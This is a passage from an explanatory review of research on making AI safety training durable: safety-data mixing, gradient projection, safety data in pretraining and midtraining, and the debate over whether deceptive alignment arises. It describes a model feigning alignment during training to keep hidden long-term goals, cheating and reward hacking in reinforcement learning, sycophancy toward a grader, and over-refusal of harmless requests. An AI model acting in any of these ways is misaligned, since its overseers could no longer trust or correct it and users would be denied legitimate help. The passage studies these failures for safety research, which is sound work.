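The simplest remedy is to keep some safety data in the mix, so that safety never stops learning. The lag model from the first section shows what this buys. Suppose each capability step lowers the refusal rate by 0.02 percentage points, each safety step closes a tenth of the gap, and a share f of all steps uses safety data. The gap settles at

(1 − f) × 0.02 / (f × 0.1).

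| Share of safety steps | Loss of refusals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points after 1,000 steps, and still growing |
| 3% | 6.5 points |
| 10% | 1.8 points |
| 30% | 0.5 points |

The first few per cent of safety data produce most of the safety gain. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that models became substantially safer, without a significant loss on standard capability tests, when safety examples made up 3% of the fine-tuning data, a few hundred in all. When they added too many, the models began refusing safe requests that merely resembled dangerous ones. Yong and Bach report that a very small amount of safety reasoning data was also enough to keep their reasoning models safe.

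A second remedy, *gradient projection*, slows capability training only where it conflicts with safety. At each step, the program computes a capability gradient g_c and a safety gradient g_s, each pointing towards improvement. If g_c · g_s is negative, the capability step would reduce safety, so the program replaces g_c with

g_c − (g_c · g_s / |g_s|²) g_s.

For example, with g_c = (3, 4) and g_s = (−1, 0), the dot product is −3 and the corrected step is (0, 4), which leaves safety unchanged to first order. The corrected step keeps a fraction 1 − cos²θ of the original step's progress on the task, where θ is the angle between the gradients. Here cos θ is −0.6, so it keeps 64%. With a milder conflict, such as cos θ = −0.1, it keeps 99%.

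Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* to protect models when some of the fine-tuning data is harmful. They report that the method preserved safety even when a large share of the data was harmful, without reducing task performance. Cruder versions lowered accuracy in mathematics, both when Ponkshe and colleagues removed changes along the safety directions and when Qi and colleagues protected the opening tokens.

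Projection also requires a fresh safety gradient at every step, which roughly doubles the gradient computation if the safety batch is as large as the capability batch. It protects only the behavior that the safety batch measures. For example, a batch of dangerous requests and refusals would not lead the program to correct an update that made the model more sycophantic toward its grader.

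## Introducing safety earlier in training

The remedies described so far protect safety behaviour that a model learned late. Developers can also teach safety while the model is still acquiring general knowledge, in the hope that behaviour learned early will be harder to remove. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies as evidence that behaviours learned in pretraining are harder to remove than those learned in later stages.

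An early intervention succeeds if it leaves the model safer after later training that contains no safety data, with little loss of capability. Both the final level of harm and the increase during later training matter. If one model goes from 5% harmful answers to 8% and another from 11% to 14%, the first is safer, but its safety was no more durable because both rates rose by 3 percentage points.

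### Was the earliest start the best?

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. They trained each model only on text rated safe until they introduced the safety data.

The researchers made the safety data from harmful web text. They rewrote some passages to keep the facts and explain the danger, and turned the worst ones into requests followed by refusals. They also scattered a special marker through harmful passages, so the model learned to predict the marker near such text. A decoding method called SafeBeam keeps ten candidate continuations at a time and uses those predictions to drop the half most likely to lead to the marker.

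The best starting point depended on the test and on the decoding method:

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised attack text | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The earliest start was best only with SafeBeam, and even then not against attack text optimised for each model. SafeBeam relies on accurate predictions of the marker, and models that started earlier had more training in making them. A simple classifier could also separate safe from harmful text more cleanly using these models' internal activations. With ordinary sampling, the model trained without the safety data was the least safe after pretraining, although all its pretraining text was safe.

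| Start | Tokens left with safety data in the mix | Average on seven capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% |

Introducing safety data early did not visibly reduce capability, and with ordinary sampling it slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests. But all four models were weak, scoring between 19.7% and 22.9% on a five-option commonsense test where guessing gives 20%.

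The second table also shows the main problem with the experiment, which is that runs that introduced safety data earlier also saw more of it. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of data. That rules out more data always being better, but a moderate amount could still work best regardless of when it is introduced. Every run that introduced safety data also kept it until the end, so the experiment doesn't test whether the effects of early safety training last after the data stops. The error bars come from sampling each model repeatedly, so they don't measure how much results would vary between pretraining runs.

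### Four kinds of early data

Other studies changed the training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) added synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) inserted a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe" plus a category, after every passage of up to about 100 words. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had each base model write out its reasoning about harmful and ordinary requests in a shared format covering the goal, relevant knowledge and likely consequences. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model the size of o4-mini.

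| Study | When | How much | What remained after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion tokens, about 1% | 9% misaligned choices, against 34% without the documents |
| Li and colleagues | Throughout pretraining, then in fine-tuning | Verdicts across 100 billion tokens | 7% harmful compliance after hostile fine-tuning with the provider's safeguards, 79.5% without them |
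| Zhao and colleagues | Between pretraining and post-training | About 200 million tokens | 5% to 11% harmful compliance after fine-tuning with no safety data, against 12% to 26% |
| OpenAI | Between pretraining and reasoning training | About 340 million tokens | A small effect on similar questions, none on average in agentic tests |

To test alignment pretraining, Tice and colleagues asked 6.9-billion-parameter models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI from the corpus lowered that to 31%, and adding examples of aligned AI behavior lowered it to 9%. The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions that had no matching documents written for them.

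The same study gives little reason to start early. In one comparison of post-trained models, those trained with documents spread throughout training made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for those given about a tenth as many documents at the very end. Average capability fell from 0.49 to 0.45 when the documents were spread throughout and to 0.47 when they came at the end. The 34% baseline in the table also makes the method look somewhat more effective than it is, because the safety data in post-training dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxicity, while the questions dealt with deception and power-seeking.

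**Safety reflection.** Li and colleagues argue that clean data alone cannot make a model safe, and they illustrate why with an artificial world of drugs and effects. A model may learn that drug B causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but it should refuse to name a drug that causes heart failure. After they deleted every sentence that went from a harmful effect to a drug, the model still gave the forbidden answer 30.6% of the time when its reply began with a suitable prefix, because it had inferred the link from sentences that went from drug to effect. Deleting all mention of harmful effects stopped this but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Verdicts lowered the rate to 7.6%, with accuracy at 75%.

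On real text, the fairest baseline is a model trained on the verdicts only in post-training. Including them in pretraining as well raised the share of unsafe responses that the model recognised from 80% to 91%. Both models kept this behaviour after harmless fine-tuning, but the baseline soon lost it under hostile fine-tuning.

That durability depended partly on two measures the provider took in the main tests. It mixed about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and added a token that prompts the model to begin a verdict. Without these measures, harmful compliance rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after hostile fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads open weights can leave both measures out.

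**Safety midtraining.** Zhao and colleagues come closest to the test set out above, because they fine-tuned the same models with and without safety examples. These are the rates of harmful compliance for Qwen3 models, each fine-tuned on its own reasoning:

| Model size | Ordinary: half safety data → none | Midtrained: half safety data → none |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.2% → 26.3% | 8.9% → 11.2% |
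| 4 billion | 10.8% → 13.6% | 5.5% → 7.6% |
| 8 billion | 12.6% → 11.6% | 3.4% → 5.1% |

The midtrained models were safer in every comparison and had higher capability scores. The evidence that their safety was more durable is mixed. The smallest midtrained model clearly lost less safety than its ordinary counterpart, but the losses were about equal at 4 billion parameters, and at 8 billion the ordinary model lost none. The reinforcement learning results are better evidence of durability. Leaving safety prompts and rewards out of GRPO lowered the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model's safety score by 13.2 points and the midtrained model's by 1.4.

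Zhao and colleagues also credit the training stage itself. Harmful compliance was 22.8% when they used a set of reasoning data for supervised fine-tuning and 7.5% when they used the same data for midtraining. But both procedures trained the base model straight after pretraining, so the difference must come from how they use the data, not their timing. For instance, midtraining also trains the model to predict the prompts.

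### Where OpenAI's results limit the other claims

Tice and colleagues had tested only supervised fine-tuning and DPO. OpenAI gave its model reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and left out safety training so that it could not mask the effect. One copy of the model had already been trained on the documents about well-behaved AIs, one on matching documents about badly behaved AIs, and one on neither.

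The three copies scored in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the gaps were smaller. In conversation tests, the two copies trained on the documents mostly scored about the same as each other and at least as well as the third. The copy trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being but worse on a blackmail scenario. In agentic tests, such as coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the averages did not differ significantly.

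A model's prior about how AIs behave can therefore change its answers to questions that resemble the documents without changing its behavior elsewhere. This limits the claim that alignment pretraining makes a model safer in general. OpenAI suggests that reading about misalignment of either kind may simply make the subject more salient. Tice and colleagues had a similarly surprising result: after post-training, their model trained on bad examples was better than the baseline.

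The result is weaker evidence about the other methods. OpenAI added one kind of document, at one point in training and in a modest amount, and acknowledges that adding such documents earlier or in larger amounts might work. Training on verdicts or worked reasoning teaches the model something it does while answering, which may transfer better than stories about other AIs. But neither method has had a comparable test with a larger model and realistic agentic tasks.

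Two other findings are consistent with OpenAI's. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that midtraining could improve a post-training pipeline in favourable conditions, but that it generalised inconsistently to behaviours the researchers had not demonstrated. Small amounts of conflicting data later in training could also override the motivation it taught. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on Tice and colleagues' documents, then fine-tuned them without safety data. At all three sizes, these models complied with harmful requests more often than ordinary models did. The gap was under 2 percentage points at the two smaller sizes, but at 8 billion parameters the compliance rate was 18.0%, compared with 11.6% for the ordinary model. The documents were not about such requests, so this mostly shows that their effect is narrow.

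### Does order decide which goals a model keeps?

A more ambitious argument for starting early concerns the model's goals. If a model already pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, and understands that training will change it if it misbehaves, it has a reason to behave well until training ends. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*. Such a model looks the same in training as one that shares its developers' aims, so the question is which kind of model is more likely to result from training.

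Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that whether a model becomes deceptively aligned may depend on what it learns first. Early in training, a model picks up rough stand-ins for the intended goal. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that is always at the right-hand edge may learn to head right. If training refined these stand-ins to match the intended goal before the model learned that it was in training, deception would not improve performance, so gradient descent would not favor it.

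Hubinger considers that order very unlikely for a complex goal. A rough proxy for the goal gets most of the available reward, so refining it soon adds little. Learning about the world, including machine learning, adds much more. The model therefore learns to represent what its trainers want more accurately than its own goals do, and training can improve performance by closing that gap. It could do so by giving the model the goal of doing whatever its trainers want, but specifying exactly whose wishes count, and in what sense, takes many corrections.

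The other way is to extend the existing proxy into a long-term goal. An agent that wants to collect coins indefinitely, and knows how training works, will do whatever training rewards so that it can collect coins later. This single change leads the agent to use everything it knows about what its trainers want. It then performs equally well whatever its long-term goal is, so training no longer corrects that goal.

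Wheaton (2023), in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, also reasons from the order in which a model learns things, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Wheaton argues that deception requires goal-directed behaviour, goals that extend beyond the current training episode, an understanding of the intended goal, and awareness of being in training. Pretraining on human text gives the model a good understanding of instructions and ethics before it has strong goals of its own. Fine-tuning then only has to direct the model towards a concept it already has, and developers can state what they want in the prompt.

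Wheaton also doubts that gradient descent could extend a goal in the way Hubinger describes, because it takes small steps and follows immediate gains. A goal that reaches slightly beyond one episode is still too short-term to make deception worthwhile, and it distracts the model from the current reward. Deception benefits a model only if it has both long-term goals and awareness of training, so having one does not lead training to develop the other. Training also corrects the stand-in goal directly on any example where it and the intended goal lead to different actions.

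The two agree that a model which adopts the intended goal early enough is probably safe. They disagree about whether understanding that goal leads a model to adopt it, and about whether small steps can turn a short-term goal into a long-term one. Pretraining doesn't settle the first point, since it teaches both what people want and how AI training works, and documents about AIs under oversight teach both at once.

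Hubinger also leaned slightly towards the view that order hardly matters. If training always ends at the simplest solution that fits the data, what a model learns early has no special influence on the result. Deception is then a worry because almost any long-term goal would produce good behaviour in a deceptive model, while an aligned model has to contain or point to the one intended goal.

### Experiments on starting points and order

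Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested the effect of training order in simulated mazes. They trained 12 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained copies of them on a second object, producing 96 two-stage agents. Each agent then chose between pairs of objects in 276 new environments.

Agents kept valuing features of the first goal after the second training stage, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the second goal's new features. Swapping the stages could then change the agent's final preferences considerably.

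This is good evidence that order can matter. It partly supports both arguments, since it suggests that good early goals may last and that bad stand-ins may too. It doesn't test Wheaton's claim that later examples correct a bad stand-in, because the second-stage mazes in this comparison contained only the new goal, so keeping the old one never lowered the agent's reward. The agents also had no representation of being in training.

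Geodesic, the research group behind alignment pretraining, uses a toy model to show how a starting point can decide between motives that earn equal reward. Each option i has a score θᵢ that sets its probability πᵢ, and reinforcement learning changes the score at the rate

πᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward),

where rᵢ is the option's reward. Between two equally rewarded options, the more common one gains faster. Suppose a model fails 90% of the time at first, and its successes come partly from aligned motives and partly from misaligned ones. Solving the equations gives:

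| Aligned share of successes at the start | Aligned share once failures fall to 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 83% |
| 60% | 92% |
| 90% | 99.6% |

The success rate is 99% in every row, so a developer watching performance would see no difference. A motive that starts with a slight lead ends up with a large one, which is the strongest theoretical case for shaping a model before reinforcement learning. With small batches, chance can also give either motive the lead. Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues in which language models built to contain a mixture of behaviours followed similar dynamics.

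A head start is much weaker protection when the bad option earns more reward. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 1. Once failures have disappeared, cheating takes over after roughly 2.5/h units of time, where h is its small starting probability. That is 250 units for h = 1% and 2,500 for h = 0.1%. Making cheating ten times rarer at the start delays this tenfold, but cheating still takes over eventually.

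That calculation assumes that training responds to even very rare behaviour, but real training can respond only to behaviour it samples. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained agents with GRPO in a simulated world where success required a new action. Whether they learned it depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with that action. Below a threshold the agents kept their old habit, above it they learned the new action, and near it the outcome was random. For N groups of eight attempts, the expected number is N × (1 − (1 − h)⁸), where h is the probability that an attempt succeeds with the new action. For 10,000 groups, that is about 80 when h is 0.1% and 0.08 when h is one in a million. If the same rule holds for cheating, early training could prevent agents from learning to cheat by making cheating so rare that they never try it.

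Work with language-model agents also suggests that a model's starting point can affect the outcome of later training even when test scores don't reveal a difference. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), two kinds of supervised fine-tuning produced models with similar benchmark results, but the same reinforcement learning then led them to different policies.

Together, these experiments make Hubinger's path-dependent world more plausible than the one in which order hardly matters, at least for short training runs. They do not establish his path to deception, since none of them shows a stand-in turning into a long-term goal. The evidence is also too weak to support Wheaton's figure of less than 1%. The o3 checkpoints in the previous section increasingly acted on beliefs about their grader, so awareness of training can affect behaviour. But Wheaton sets aside models that pursue reward directly,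 and the o3 results don't show hidden long-term goals. OpenAI's experiment doesn't settle the question either, because a deceptive model could pass the same tests as an aligned one.

### Small models, narrow tests and the cost of starting again

Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the results conflict on the effect of model size. Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity suggests that pretraining should influence larger models more strongly. Li and colleagues found that verdicts in pretraining helped at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but models that learned them only in post-training improved quickly with size and narrowed the gap in recognising harm. OpenAI's model, the most realistic of those tested, showed the least benefit.

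The measures are narrow too. Sam, Li, Zhao and their colleagues mainly count compliance with harmful requests, and a model can score perfectly on that by refusing too much. When Zhao and colleagues midtrained a model only on unsafe prompts, harmful compliance fell to zero, but refusals of harmless requests rose sharply. A mix with 25% unsafe prompts worked best overall. Tice and colleagues test whether a model chooses the better of two written options instead of counting refusals, but making that choice is very different from acting well over a long task.

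The most practical objection is that pretraining takes far more computation than fine-tuning. One of Sam and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 5,000 H100 GPU-hours, compared with about 16 for fine-tuning, and pretraining a frontier model takes vastly more. A developer who builds a safety policy into pretraining can't realistically repeat it whenever the policy changes.

Adding the safety material near the end of training avoids most of this computing time. Tice and colleagues' full runs took about 20,000 processor-hours each, but their end-of-training version added only a billion tokens to 550 billion, which would take roughly 40 hours at the same speed per token. Developers could also divide the material by how long it is likely to stay valid. Explanations of why a poison is dangerous will remain useful under any policy, so they can go into pretraining. Rules about which chemistry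 questions to answer may change within months and are better left to post-training, where developers can revise them with little computation, though later capability training can also erode them more easily.
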